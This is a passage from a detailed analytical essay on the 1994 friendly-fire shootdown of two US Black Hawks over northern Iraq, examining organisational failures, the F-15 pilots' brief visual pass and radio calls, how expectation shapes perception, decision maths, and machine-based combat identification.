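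*Engineering a Safer World* applies Leveson's model to the whole hierarchy. The model treats an accident as a failure of control, and each level has to enforce safety constraints on the level below. One constraint required the AWACS crew to warn fighters that were targeting friendly aircraft. To do that, a controller needs an accurate picture of the situation, a workable procedure, a way to give instructions, and feedback on what is happening. The analyst looks for what was missing at each level and then asks why the level above allowed it.

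A model that explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints connects errors that otherwise look like separate lapses. The en route controller thought the helicopters were near the border, the Airborne Command Element thought they were on the ground, and the zone controller did not know about them. Higher up, Pilkington believed that the AWACS monitored the helicopters well because he had formed that impression while flying aboard as a passenger, and there was no formal audit to correct it. The model also covers timing, since the pilots acted faster than anyone above them could give instructions. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any accident, because an analyst who lists the constraints afterwards can describe every error as a failure to enforce one without showing which error mattered most.

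Leveson accepts much of what Snook says about drift and also describes crews replacing written procedures with more efficient ones. She disagrees with him mainly about the AWACS crew. Snook attributes the missing handover to the broken console, which separated the two controllers. Leveson answers that en route controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side, and that this controller could not have passed on a location he did not know. Snook also stresses that the crew had never trained as a team. Leveson finds this unconvincing because experienced staff were just as unsure who was responsible, and she blames the lack of guidance from above. Snook suggests that a habit of keeping radio calls short discouraged controllers from correcting the wrong Mode I code, but Leveson points out that they had months to raise it by other means.

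The evidence on the handover and the code favours Leveson, because both problems existed before this crew arrived. A better-trained team in the usual seats would probably have inherited them. Snook's emphasis on a weak team is more convincing for the minutes after 10:23. By then the crew could see, without a handover or a list of code names, that IFF replies were coming from the area the F-15s had reported. A more practised crew might have said "paints" at 10:25 or told the fighters to wait while they checked.

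### The disciplinary outcome

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Investigators charged the Airborne Command Element and four members of the AWACS crew with dereliction of duty. The officer who conducted the preliminary inquiry advised against negligent homicide charges, calling the pilots' misidentification an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". This view was generous to the crew, because their duties included identifying unknown aircraft for the fighters.

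Only the senior director, Captain Jim Wang, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him in June 1995. *Engineering a Safer World* gives his charge as negligent homicide, but GAO, which reviewed the trial transcripts, identifies it as dereliction of duty. The other four received letters of reprimand, as did both F-15 pilots. Pilkington received a milder letter of admonition and lost his command. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff disqualified the two pilots from aviation service for three years and barred Wang and the two controllers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

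## The visual pass, the wingman's reply and the decision to fire

Wickson and May had no friendly helicopters on their flow sheet and no warning from the AWACS when they flew down to look. Wickson told GAO that he was worried about ground fire, hitting the terrain and a possible air threat, so he stayed high as long as he could. His look at the first helicopter lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". May said his own look lasted "between 2 and 3 seconds" and that he was farther away.

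### What the pilots could have seen

According to *Tragedy*, a National Interest article that draws on a book by the aviation writer Steve Davies, Wickson flew at 450 knots past a helicopter travelling at 130 knots, at a height of 500 feet and 1,000 feet to its left. Andrus's opinion does not give the speeds, heights and distances behind the board's finding that the pilots were unlikely to have seen markings.

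If Wickson was 500 feet above the helicopter, the shortest distance between them was √(500² + 1,000²), or about 1,120 feet. If the article's 500 feet is height above the ground, he was slightly closer, but at least 1,000 feet away. The helicopters were flying south-east and the fighters came from the north-west, so Wickson was overtaking at the difference between their speeds, which was 320 knots, or about 540 feet per second.

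At that speed, Wickson would have been within 1,500 feet of the helicopter for about 3.7 seconds, which matches his estimate of how long he looked. If he stopped looking as he drew level with it, he started looking 2,000 to 2,400 feet away, slightly less than the half-mile that Twitchell's *Designing the Visual Identification Training Solution* gives as the distance of the misidentification.

A person with normal eyesight can make out details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across, or roughly the distance divided by 3,440. The table assumes that each pilot saw the flag square-on and that May flew at Wickson's speed and 2,000 feet to the side, the distance The National Interest reports.

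| Moment | Distance (feet) | Smallest visible detail (inches) | Apparent height of a 3-foot flag (arcminutes) | Movement across the view (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickson, three seconds before drawing level | 1,970 | 6.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Wickson, one second before | 1,240 | 4.3 | 8 | 22 |
| Wickson, drawing level | 1,120 | 3.9 | 9 | 28 |
| May, drawing level | 2,000 or more | 7.0 or more | 5 or less | 15 or less |

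The Black Hawks carried American flags on their doors, fuel tanks and elsewhere. On a flag three feet high, each of the 13 stripes is about 2.8 inches wide, too narrow for Wickson to make out even at his closest point. The flag would have looked like a small pale patch with a dark corner. Three seconds earlier, the whole flag would have looked about as tall as the smallest letters that someone with normal eyesight can read on an eye chart, and Wickson was seeing it at an angle.

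As the distance shrank, the helicopter also moved faster across his view. Eyes can follow smooth movement at 28 degrees per second reasonably well, but if they stop following for a twentieth of a second, the image slides by more than five times the width of a five-foot flag. Wickson also had to avoid mountains.

The calculation therefore describes the best case, in which a pilot knows where to look and does nothing else. In *The Tomcat Legacy*, a thread on a forum for military aviators, HackerF15E, who writes as a retired F-15E flier, recalls a test of how pilots do in practice. They made about 20 passes at 300 knots, 500 to 1,000 feet from a Black Hawk with a 3-by-5-foot flag on its side. No pilot made out the flag, although it was large enough to see at those distances. They recognised the helicopter only when they saw the shape of its nose from the front. This is an unconfirmed memory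 under a pseudonym, perhaps of the board's own filmed re-creation, and deserves little weight by itself, but it agrees with the board's finding.

If HackerF15E is right about the nose, Wickson's path was poor for identification. He came from behind, so he could not see the nose until he had passed it. He was flying as if the helicopter were a gunship, so he then pulled up and to the right, over the top of it, to avoid any forward-firing weapons. That manoeuvre lost him the view most likely to show that it was not a gunship.

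Wickson could still see the helicopter's general outline and its short wings with something hanging from them. From the side at 1,120 feet, a 50-foot fuselage spans about two and a half degrees, five times the width of the full moon. According to The National Interest, he also saw that the helicopter was green. The Army's solid dark green, which HeyJoe considers an obvious giveaway, would have helped only a pilot who knew that Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan. Nobody had taught these two pilots the Iraqi colours.

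A pilot was therefore almost as likely to see no American flags on a Black Hawk as on a Hind, which had none, so not seeing them was very weak evidence of an enemy. Wickson told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag either, so the identification depended almost entirely on the helicopters' outline.

Flying more slowly would have helped. At 250 knots on the same path, Wickson would have been within 1,500 feet of the helicopter for nearly ten seconds, and it would have crossed his view at no more than about 10 degrees per second. But he would also have spent more time low and slow over ground that he thought was dangerous.

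### Fuel tanks, training pictures and the booklet

A Hind carries its weapons on short wings. The two Black Hawks also had short wings that day, with extra fuel tanks mounted on them, so they shared with the Hind one of the few features a pilot could pick out at speed. Leveson and colleagues report that none of the Black Hawk pictures in the F-15 pilots' training showed these tanks, so to a pilot trained on those pictures, the wings would seem to rule out a Black Hawk.

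The pictures also showed the helicopters from the wrong angle. Air Force pilots learned many aircraft from "beer shots", deliberately blurry images that resemble what a pilot sees in flight. But the Army had supplied the helicopter photographs, and its photographers had taken them from the ground, where soldiers usually see helicopters, rather than from above, as a fighter pilot sees them. The F-15 pilots also spent very little time studying Army helicopters, which they rarely met because the jets flew so much higher.

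In an opinion included in the printed edition of GAO's 1997 *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, Andrus adds that neither pilot had received recent, adequate recognition training. According to Twitchell, an instructor usually projected worn slides in the squadron's ready room and questioned the whole group. Sessions were infrequent, and pilots could help one another with the answers. Twitchell's company developed the replacement software, so he had a reason to make the old method look bad. But the Air Force evidently agreed that slides and video were not enough, because in January 1996 it distributed a programme that showed aircraft from many angles, in all configurations and paint schemes.

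Before the shootdown, senior officials saw less need for this kind of preparation. Eflein quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that flights supporting UN peacekeeping had not required special training programmes and that briefings before each mission were sufficient.

According to The National Interest, Wickson first radioed "Hind", then corrected himself to "Hip", the NATO name for a Soviet-designed transport helicopter. He then checked a booklet of aircraft silhouettes he carried in the cockpit and went back to "Hind". Leveson and colleagues also describe him checking the booklet, which pilots called a "goody book", but do not mention that he changed his mind.

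The pilot showed some care by consulting the booklet, but it could not supply details he had missed during the pass. He was comparing printed outlines with his memory of a few seconds' view. Even a page on the Black Hawk would have misled him if it showed the helicopter without tanks. He also seems to have been choosing between two Soviet designs, since he later said that a Black Hawk had not crossed his mind. He had given the same helicopter two different names within moments, which was a good reason to look again.

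Twitchell's software showed pilots a five-second fly-by and trained them to record the aircraft's features before picking its name from a list. Within days of the shootdown, commanders had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades to make the helicopters easier to recognise from above.

### "Tally two"

After his pass, Wickson turned back, saw the second helicopter about two miles behind the first and reported two Hinds to the AWACS. He then asked May to confirm. The National Interest quotes him as saying "confirm Hinds" and adds that he later reported hearing "Standby" in reply. May flew past the rear helicopter and radioed "tally two".

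May has maintained that his "tally" call meant only that he saw two helicopters. Wickson took it as agreement that they were Hinds, and the accident board thought that reasonable. Fighter pilots normally say "tally" when they see a target or a possible enemy, and "visual" when they see a friendly aircraft, so May's call implied more than a count, even if he did not intend it to.

HackerF15E, who says he uses the exchange as a case study, offers an explanation in which neither pilot lied. In this version, Wickson said "tally two Hinds, confirm?" and meant it as a question, but May heard it as a statement. May then said "tally" because he thought his leader had already identified the helicopters as hostile. Leveson and colleagues mention a policy of minimizing radio calls, which discouraged pilots from clearing up such doubts. They also cite Piper's report that instructors have since used these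 calls as an example of very bad radio communication.

The sources disagree about whether Wickson waited for May's answer. The military judge who investigated the charges against May considered this decisive, reasoning that if Wickson had announced the attack before May replied, he had relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. May had said three times, first on his cockpit tape, that Wickson overrode the request for confirmation, and Wickson had begun to play down how much he needed it. The judge concluded that the announcement had probably come first and recommended dropping the charges. The National Interest instead places the announcement after May's reply, with Wickson telling the AWACS that May had "tallied two 'Hinds'" and that they were engaged.

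May's consistency and the early date of his first account support the judge's version. That version is better for May and worse for Wickson, because in it Wickson had already announced the attack and was no longer waiting for a second opinion. In the other version, Wickson acted on a reply that did not answer his question, then relayed it to the AWACS as if it had.

Each pilot drew confidence from the other. May later told GAO that they should have flown past again, but that at the time he was "comfortable with the decision". He had not identified the helicopters as Hinds, so his comfort must have come largely from Wickson's call, while Wickson counted May's reply as support for his own identification. May was an instructor and the squadron's commander, and he had shot down a Hind three years earlier, so Wickson had good reason to trust his judgement. This made May's failure to say that he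 was unsure more damaging. Even a clear "yes" would have been weaker confirmation than it seemed, because May had heard "Hind" before taking his own shorter and more distant look.

### No second pass and no report

After the calls, the fighters flew to a point about ten miles north-west of the helicopters to set up the attack. Wickson assigned himself the rear helicopter and May the front one, and he fired from about four miles. At the speeds of the first pass, flying out to ten miles and closing again to four would take just over two minutes, not counting the turn. So the pilots had time to ask another question on the radio while getting into position.

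The pilots had much more time available. The helicopters were still 40 miles from the southern edge of the zone, according to The National Interest, and at 130 knots they needed at least 18 minutes to reach it. The Mission Director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters crossed that boundary. Hinds also posed little danger to the F-15s. Leveson and colleagues quote an expert who joked that a Hind could threaten an F-15 only if the fighter was almost stationary in front of it. HeyJoe recalls being cleared to fire on an unidentified helicopter during the 1991 Gulf War and breaking off because cloud prevented a clear view, after which the AWACS declared the helicopter friendly.

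Wickson feared ground fire and the mountains, so it was reasonable to avoid another low pass. Those dangers justified staying high and asking for help, but they did not reduce the danger that firing posed to whoever was in the helicopters.

Identifying the helicopters as Hinds also did not establish that they were Iraqi. Wickson acknowledged to GAO that they had not acted in a hostile way and that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He made no separate check of their nationality. According to Leveson and colleagues' summary of the accident report, briefings had simplified the rules of engagement, and some pilots did not know that they had to consider a defector seeking safe conduct or an aircraft in distress. Even an Iraqi Hind might have been defecting or in distress.

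The pilots also failed to give the Airborne Command Element the report that the Airspace Control Order required, although both had read the order. They spoke to the AWACS controller, but that could not replace the report while the Airborne Command Element was available.

The board's senior legal adviser told GAO that the board's report had passed over this lapse because the Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept and because such calls "may not have been common practice". But that officer had only overheard the intercept and waited for the pilots to ask for guidance, whereas a direct report would have made him respond. The board also did not know that the director of operations had told the F-15 detachment's representative, at a meeting about a week earlier, to follow the order, which weakens the second reason. GAO could not establish that May, who commanded the detachment,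 had attended the meeting, but officials said that the whole fighter community knew about the instruction.

### Rivalry and honest error

The instruction followed the intercept that another Airborne Command Element had called off, apparently on 7 April. Officials told GAO about wider problems. The air component had held a safety meeting in late February or early March after near-collisions in the air and unsafe refuelling and take-offs. Pilkington, the task force commander, saw a possible gap in supervision because his staff included no F-15 pilot. He asked for one several times. His superiors said they could not spare anyone, but they found one after the shootdown.

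Pilkington believed the pilots hurried because they wanted to shoot something down before the F-16s arrived. F-16 pilots had made the only fighter shootdown of Provide Comfort and all those over Bosnia, and officials thought the usual rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had intensified. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, which had entered at 10:20. Wickson fired at 10:30. Pilkington argued that calling the chain of command would have slowed the pilots down and made them miss their chance.

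The timing is consistent with rivalry, but it is only circumstantial evidence. Pilkington was an F-16 pilot who lost his command over the shootdown, so he had reason to favour an explanation that centred on the F-15 pilots' motives. The opinion of the F-15 squadron's own operations officer is harder to discount. He told GAO that the pilots acted too hastily and should have asked more questions, although he did not attribute this to rivalry. The board's senior legal adviser thought the pilots' attitude was unnecessarily aggressive.

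The haste also has less discreditable explanations. Leveson and colleagues note Snook's suggestion that fighter training makes quick defensive reactions automatic, though he also points out that peacetime pilots rarely get a chance to fight. A pilot who believes he has found enemy gunships may also see no reason to delay. May reportedly said of the second helicopter, "Stick a fork in him — he's done!" HeyJoe finds the remark revealing. It suggests that May was pleased, but a pilot who believed he had just destroyed an Iraqi gunship might well be pleased even if he had not been competing with anyone.

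Wickson's conduct fits an honest misidentification. He reported the contact twice, corrected himself aloud, checked the booklet, asked for confirmation and sent one more IFF query before firing. None of this makes sense if he suspected the helicopters were American and wanted to shoot anyway, and no investigator alleged that he did. Yet he treated none of the doubtful results as a reason to stop, and fired without a clear answer from May or a reply to the query.

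Rivalry and honest error could both have contributed. The poor view, the fuel tanks, the inadequate training and the belief that the zone was empty are enough to explain why Wickson called the helicopters Hinds, but not why he accepted so little evidence when he had time to get more. Either eagerness for a kill or certainty that he was right would explain that. The pilots' accounts are not enough to determine which mattered more, since both men gave them while facing possible prosecution, and there is no recording from Wickson's cockpit. The evidence for the misperception is considerably stronger than the evidence for the motive, which consists mostly of other officers' opinions.

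## How expectation changes what people see and what they check

Wickson expected to find no friendly aircraft in the zone. When he found two helicopters, he called them Hinds and fired with little further evidence. "Expectation" is a fair short explanation, but the word covers four processes that can occur separately and need different remedies.

| Process | What expectation changes | Example from 14 April |
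|---|---|---|
| Filling in | What an observer sees in an unclear view | Wickson could not tell a Black Hawk's fuel tanks from a Hind's weapons, and saw a Hind |
| Lowered standard of proof | How much evidence an observer requires before acting | He fired after a single look of three to four seconds |
| Selective search | Which questions an observer asks | He asked May to "confirm Hinds", not to describe what he saw |
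| Discounting | How much weight an observer gives to contrary evidence | He carried on after a friendly Mode IV reply, which he later called an anomaly |

If a pilot's expectation fills in an unclear view, he really does see a Hind, so telling him to be careful will not help much. He needs better training pictures or a better look. If expectation instead lowers his standard of proof, he may know that his view was poor and still think it good enough. A rule requiring a second pass would stop him from acting on it.

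The remedy for selective search is to ask more open-ended questions. *We see what we think we're looking for* (2022), an article by the diving-safety company The Human Diver on lessons from the shootdown, recommends questions that can't be answered yes or no. "What do you see?" would have required May to describe the helicopters. To keep pilots from discounting a friendly reply, commanders could order them to break off whenever one appears, however briefly, until someone has explained it.

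### How a strong expectation outweighs evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an expectation with new evidence. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the aircraft is hostile before new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the aircraft is hostile, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the aircraft is friendly. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

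Suppose a pilot believes that no friendly aircraft are in the zone and puts the odds that an unknown contact is hostile at 49 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. The figure is illustrative, since no inquiry measured Wickson's confidence. Suppose also that the unanswered IFF queries, taken together, are twice as likely with a hostile aircraft as with a friendly one, and that an outline with short, loaded wings is three times as likely. The odds rise to 49 × 2 × 3, or 294 to 1.

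A pilot who knew that Black Hawks regularly flew in the zone, and that no Iraqi helicopter had entered it in three years, might instead have started with odds of 1 to 49 that the helicopters were hostile. The same evidence would have raised those odds only to 6 to 49, an 11 per cent chance. The two pilots see the same things and reason equally well, but one is almost certain the helicopters are hostile and the other thinks they are much more likely to be friendly.

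Even a likelihood ratio of 3 may overstate the evidence from the helicopter's outline. If a pilot's expectation was so strong that he would have seen a Hind whichever helicopter was in front of him, his sighting has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the helicopter was a Hind. He will still experience it as confirmation, and so count his expectation twice, once as the prior and again as something he saw.

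The friendly Mode IV reply should have shifted the odds toward friendly. The size of the shift depends on how often a fighter's display shows a friendly symbol for a hostile target, which nobody knows. The table uses starting odds of 49 to 1 and an assumed 50% chance that a Black Hawk with an unreliable signal would produce a brief reply. It counts the later missing replies together as one piece of evidence, twice as likely if the aircraft was hostile.

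| How often a hostile target produces a false friendly reply | Chance of a friend after the reply | Chance of a friend after the later blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 91% | 84% |
| 1 time in 100 | 51% | 34% |
| 1 time in 20 | 17% | 9% |

At the highest error rate, a careful reasoner who started with odds of 49 to 1 against a friend would agree with Wickson that the reply was probably an anomaly. So it can be rational to doubt a contrary signal. But the reply would still have raised the chance of a friend from 2 per cent to at least 9 per cent, and the tests that found no fault in Wickson's equipment suggest that the true error rate was lower.

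Whether a 9 per cent chance of killing friends is acceptable depends on the costs of each mistake. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates two things that affect such a choice. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes friend from enemy. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer says "enemy". To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a pilot should fire only when the likelihood ratio of all his evidence is greater than:

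β = (probability of friend ÷ probability of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The probabilities are those the pilot held before the evidence, and each cost is the loss compared with making the right choice. If the prior odds of a Hind are 49 to 1 and the costs are equal, β is 1/49, so he should fire unless the evidence favours a friend by at least 49 to 1. If killing friends is 1,000 times as bad as letting a Hind go, β is 1,000/49, or about 20. The blank queries and the outline together favoured a Hind by only six to one, so even a pilot who was 98 per cent sure beforehand that he was facing a Hind should have held his fire.

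The next table also includes the quality of the view, measured as sensitivity (d′). In the usual model, the evidence from friends and enemies forms two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. All four rows use the same prior of 49 to 1.

| View | Cost of shooting a friend, compared with sparing an enemy | Friends the pilot would shoot | Enemies the pilot would shoot |
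|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (d′ = 1) | Equal | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Good (d′ = 3) | Equal | 42% | 99.7% |
| Poor (d′ = 1) | 1,000 times | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Good (d′ = 3) | 1,000 times | 0.6% | 69% |

If the pilot has a poor view and treats both kinds of error as equally bad, he shoots nearly everything, and looking makes almost no difference. If he treats killing friends as the much worse error, a poor view almost never justifies firing. The formula also assumes that he must choose at once, but Wickson could have used some fuel and a few minutes to look again or ask for help.

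### What experiments have found

Bruner and Postman (1949) reported a classic experiment on filling in in *On the Perception of Incongruity*. They showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then for longer and longer, up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

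The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 for an altered one. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about a tenth of the altered ones even at a full second. All but one of the students at some point reported an altered card as a normal one, sometimes with considerable assurance. For example, they reported a red six of spades as an ordinary six of spades or as a six of hearts. Half the students also reported in-between colours for the red spades and clubs, such as purple or "rusty black".

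Students recognised altered cards much faster once they had seen others like them. Those whose first card was altered needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. The time fell to 230 milliseconds after one altered card and to 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards brought no improvement, which suggests that the students had learned to expect oddities and were not just getting used to the device, though Bruner and Postman could not fully separate the two effects.

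*Perception*, a text for intelligence analysts, concludes from the experiment that expectations keep influencing people even when they know about contrary data and try to allow for it. The results only partly support this. Experienced students still took three times as long over an altered card as over a normal one, but they had cut the original delay by three-quarters. Fighter pilots could get equivalent practice from training flights in which a friendly helicopter appears where the schedule lists none. Greitzer and Andrews (2008) examine broadly similar training, meant to overcome mistaken expectations and the emotions that distort identification in combat.

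The card experiment is old and small. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. They wrote that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity. People may just be slow to recognize things they have rarely seen, which would also describe an F-15 pilot looking at a Black Hawk with wing tanks. Wickson also had seconds to look, rather than the milliseconds allowed in the experiment, and distance and angle limited what he could make out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people fill in what they see poorly, but it cannot show how often a pilot would do so.

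Another line of research more closely resembles the pilot's approach from behind. In 1964, Bruner and Potter found that people were slower to recognise an object when they had watched a blurred picture of it gradually come into focus. They thought that viewers held on to a wrong guess until something plainly contradicted it. Other researchers have suggested that several possible answers compete and delay the right one. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (2020) reports experiments that favour a third explanation, that viewers initially group the blurred parts of the picture wrongly and this grouping shapes what they see afterwards. If that is right, a pilot who watches a distant speck grow into a helicopter might do better to turn away and start again from another angle than to keep looking.

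Expectation also affects how people search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated baggage screening by asking volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent and gave up sooner on pictures where they had found nothing. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that rarity mainly made searchers less willing to report a target. They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms, so they had not become much worse at telling a target from clutter.

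A friendly marking is a rare target for a pilot who believes there are no friendly aircraft in the zone, and the search experiments suggest that he would stop looking for one too early. But the volunteers in those experiments could look for as long as they liked, while Wickson probably could not have made out a flag on his pass however hard he looked. Low expectation therefore explains why he didn't come back for another look better than it explains what he missed on the pass.

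The closest experiment on the decision to shoot involved police. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 serving officers through a simulated call about a possible trespasser, who suddenly pulled out a mobile phone. When the dispatcher had said that the man seemed to be holding a gun, 62 per cent of the officers shot him, compared with 28 per cent when they had no information about what he was holding and 6 per cent when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone. All the officers saw the same man make the same movement, so the difference came from what the dispatcher had told them.

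Like the F-15 pilots' flow sheet, the dispatcher's message gave armed people wrong information about what to expect. But the officers had a fraction of a second and believed their lives were at risk, while Wickson had minutes and faced helicopters that could hardly harm him. A false message probably affects a pilot's quick look in the same way, but the F-15 pilots were not under the time pressure that might excuse the officers.

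Research on fighter pilots has mostly examined whether the members of a flight understand the situation in the same way, rather than how expectation affects what they see and check. *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat* (Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen, 2023) studied 16 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots flying simulators in flights of four. After each mission, the pilots rated how accurately they had understood the situation in the minute before a missile launch, and how closely their understanding had matched their colleagues'. Across 58 launches, half by each side, both ratings were higher when the flight succeeded.

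Agreement and accuracy tended to go together, but Mansikka and colleagues note that when accuracy is low, pilots can be wrong in the same way or in different ways. Wickson and May were wrong in the same way about who was in the zone, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. The study did not test misidentification. The pilots also rated themselves while watching a replay of what had happened, which could have affected their memory of what they had believed.

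Military history has cases of expectation misleading people who carry live weapons, a situation no laboratory result covers. Owskey (1996), in *Fratricide*, a US Army War College paper, describes the Allied landing on Kiska, an island off Alaska, in August 1943. The Japanese garrison had left weeks earlier, and aerial reconnaissance had indicated as much, but the commander invaded in full force anyway. Soldiers fired at shapes in thick fog, and one man threw grenades at a "patrol" that was shouting at him to stop. Every enemy soldier they thought they saw came from expectation. By Owskey's count, their own side's bullets had killed 24 men by the following night. The paper has slips, at one point calling the helicopters lost in 1994 Apaches, so its figures need some caution.

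### Snook's account of the pilots' reasoning

Snook explains the misidentification by what the pilots saw, what they expected to see and what they wanted to see. Their view was ambiguous, their expectation was strong, and a fighter pilot in peacetime hopes for the chance to shoot down an enemy. Snook prefers to describe the pilots as making sense of a situation rather than choosing between "Hind" and "Black Hawk". In his account, Wickson never weighed the two, because by the time he reached the helicopters only "Hind" made sense to him. This analysis led Snook to conclude that he might have made the same mistake.

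The Human Diver, which draws on Snook's book, lists the cues that made a Hind seem the only possibility. Besides the schedule, the IFF queries and the silence from the AWACS, the F-15 pilots heard no helicopter crew on the radio frequency that all friendly aircraft in the zone were supposed to use. The fuel tanks also looked like rocket pods, because a pilot above them could see only the tip and tail of each. In the article's version of the radio calls, May plainly identifies Hinds, but the accident board found that he never did, so that part needs more caution.

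Leveson and colleagues report Snook's suggestion that the pilots' expectations also shaped what they heard. This would explain how Wickson could ask May for confirmation and take the reply, "tally two", as a yes. Leveson and colleagues add that airline pilots and controllers have the same problem and use standard phrases to reduce it, a protection that May's non-standard reply removed.

The article also quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who reversed a proverb to say that believing is seeing. Weick was thinking partly of beliefs that make themselves come true. One of Owskey's cases from the 1991 Gulf War fits that idea. An American cavalry unit mistook American engineers for Iraqis, challenged them, shouted a warning in Arabic and fired over their heads. The engineers, who thought the cavalry were Iraqis, ran away, as Iraqis might have done, and a cavalry gunner killed one of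 them. The helicopters over northern Iraq, by contrast, flew steadily on, and Wickson kept his belief without any support from their behaviour.

Snook's third element, desire, is the hardest to isolate. In the formula for β, expecting an enemy changes the probabilities, while wanting a kill makes sparing an enemy seem worse. Both lower the amount of evidence a pilot requires and would produce the same hasty shot. The same facts therefore also fit Owskey's view, which blames friendly fire in general on "undisciplined aggressiveness".

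### Was it confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. On one view, it is unfair to accuse the pilots of this bias, because they reasoned soundly from false information. Leveson and colleagues lean towards this view, tracing the pilots' errors to wrong mental models of what a Black Hawk looked like, who was in the zone and possibly what the rules required. Anyone with the same models might have reached the same conclusion.

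Wickson's repeated IFF queries give this view some support. The queries could identify a friendly aircraft but could not confirm an enemy one, so a pilot who wanted to avoid contrary evidence would have had no reason to send them.

The other view emphasizes the friendly Mode IV reply and the fact that neither pilot made a second pass. False information can explain why a pilot starts at odds of 49 to 1, but not why a friendly reply did not change his plan. Air Force leaders blamed the pilots' conduct, though not in psychological terms. The director of operations told GAO that the shootdown happened because the two men lacked training and the discipline to follow established guidelines. The Chief of Staff disqualified Wickson from flying, citing his "demonstrated lack of judgment."

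The friendly reply is the best evidence of bias, but it is ambiguous because Wickson did not call it an anomaly until nine days later. He may have dismissed it in the air, or he may have found that explanation afterwards, when he needed one. His actions suggest that he at least partly discounted it at the time, since he tested again after a friendly result but moved towards an attack after blank ones. Testing again was sensible because the symbol had vanished within a second. But it was a mistake to treat the later blanks as cancelling the reply, since a weak signal from a friendly aircraft would explain both.

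The request to "confirm Hinds" also fits the label, since it invited one particular answer. The lack of a second pass fits less well, because a pilot who lowers his standard of proof can weigh everything he has seen fairly and still stop looking too soon. A second pass would not have guaranteed a correct answer. In another of Owskey's Gulf War cases, an American attack pilot made two passes to identify Iraqi vehicles and then fired a missile that killed seven US Marines. Investigators blamed a technical malfunction, but others familiar with the case said the pilot had misidentified the target.

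Hindsight makes all these judgements harsher, and a fair criticism has to rest on what the pilots knew before they fired. Anyone who knows that the helicopters were American sees the one-second reply as clear evidence that they were friendly. Wickson saw a symbol flicker on a display, and nobody recorded how often pilots over Iraq saw such flickers and rightly ignored them. May told GAO that they should have flown past again, but he himself called this hindsight.

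By that test, it is unfair to blame Wickson for failing to recognise a Black Hawk, since his training pictures and his view gave him little chance, or for believing the flow sheet. But even without knowing who was aboard, he knew that the reply had appeared, that missing replies did not prove an enemy, that the helicopters had done nothing hostile and that his orders required a report to the Airborne Command Element. The pilots' false information made it reasonable to suspect Hinds, but they already knew enough that they should have waited.

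## When a machine identification counts as independent evidence

If a machine aboard Wickson's F-15 had also labelled the helicopters "Hind", its agreement would have been useful evidence only if it could have given a different label when he was wrong. That depends on what the machine measures and how its makers prepared it. Its identification counts as independent evidence if its errors have different causes from the errors in the evidence the pilot already has.

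### What a machine can measure

Some machine identifications depend on messages from the other aircraft. Aircraft can answer IFF queries or report their positions and identities over a datalink, a digital radio network, and a computer then marks them as friendly on the pilot's display. D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, reports that a new combined interrogator and transponder completed certification in October. Better equipment should lose fewer replies, but when a computer labels an aircraft "unknown" or "hostile" only because an IFF reply is missing, the label gives no new evidence to a pilot who has already seen that there was no reply.

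Radar can identify an aircraft without its cooperation. *Helicopter Blade Parameter Extraction for Purposes of Radar Target Identification* (Cilliers, 2010) separates methods that use an aircraft's fixed parts from methods that use its moving parts. For fixed parts, a common measurement is the range profile, which divides the echo into slices by distance and records the strength of each. The slices are c/2B deep, where c is the speed of light and B is the radar's bandwidth, so a bandwidth of one gigahertz gives slices of 15 centimetres. Anything hung under a wing adds its own reflections. Moving parts such as propellers, rotors and jet-engine blades shift the frequency of the echo slightly, up when they move towards the radar and down when they move away.

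A computer can also compare an aircraft's radio and radar transmissions with a library of known transmitters. A match identifies only the transmitter, so the computer still has to infer which aircraft carries it, and the method doesn't work on an aircraft that isn't transmitting. The last source is a visible or infrared camera. A long lens might have shown a flag that Wickson could not see, but a classifier that relies on the helicopter's outline could make the same mistake about fuel tanks as a pilot.

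Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that an AI model had put an "independent Combat ID" on an F-35 pilot's display, the first time a tactical AI model had done this in flight. According to NextGen Defense, the model resolved ambiguities between radio emitters whose signals overlapped. The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot remains entirely responsible for the final decision. In the announcement, "independent" means that the model generates the identification itself, which does not establish that the model's errors have different causes from those of the pilot or the other sensors.

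### From a signal to a type and a score

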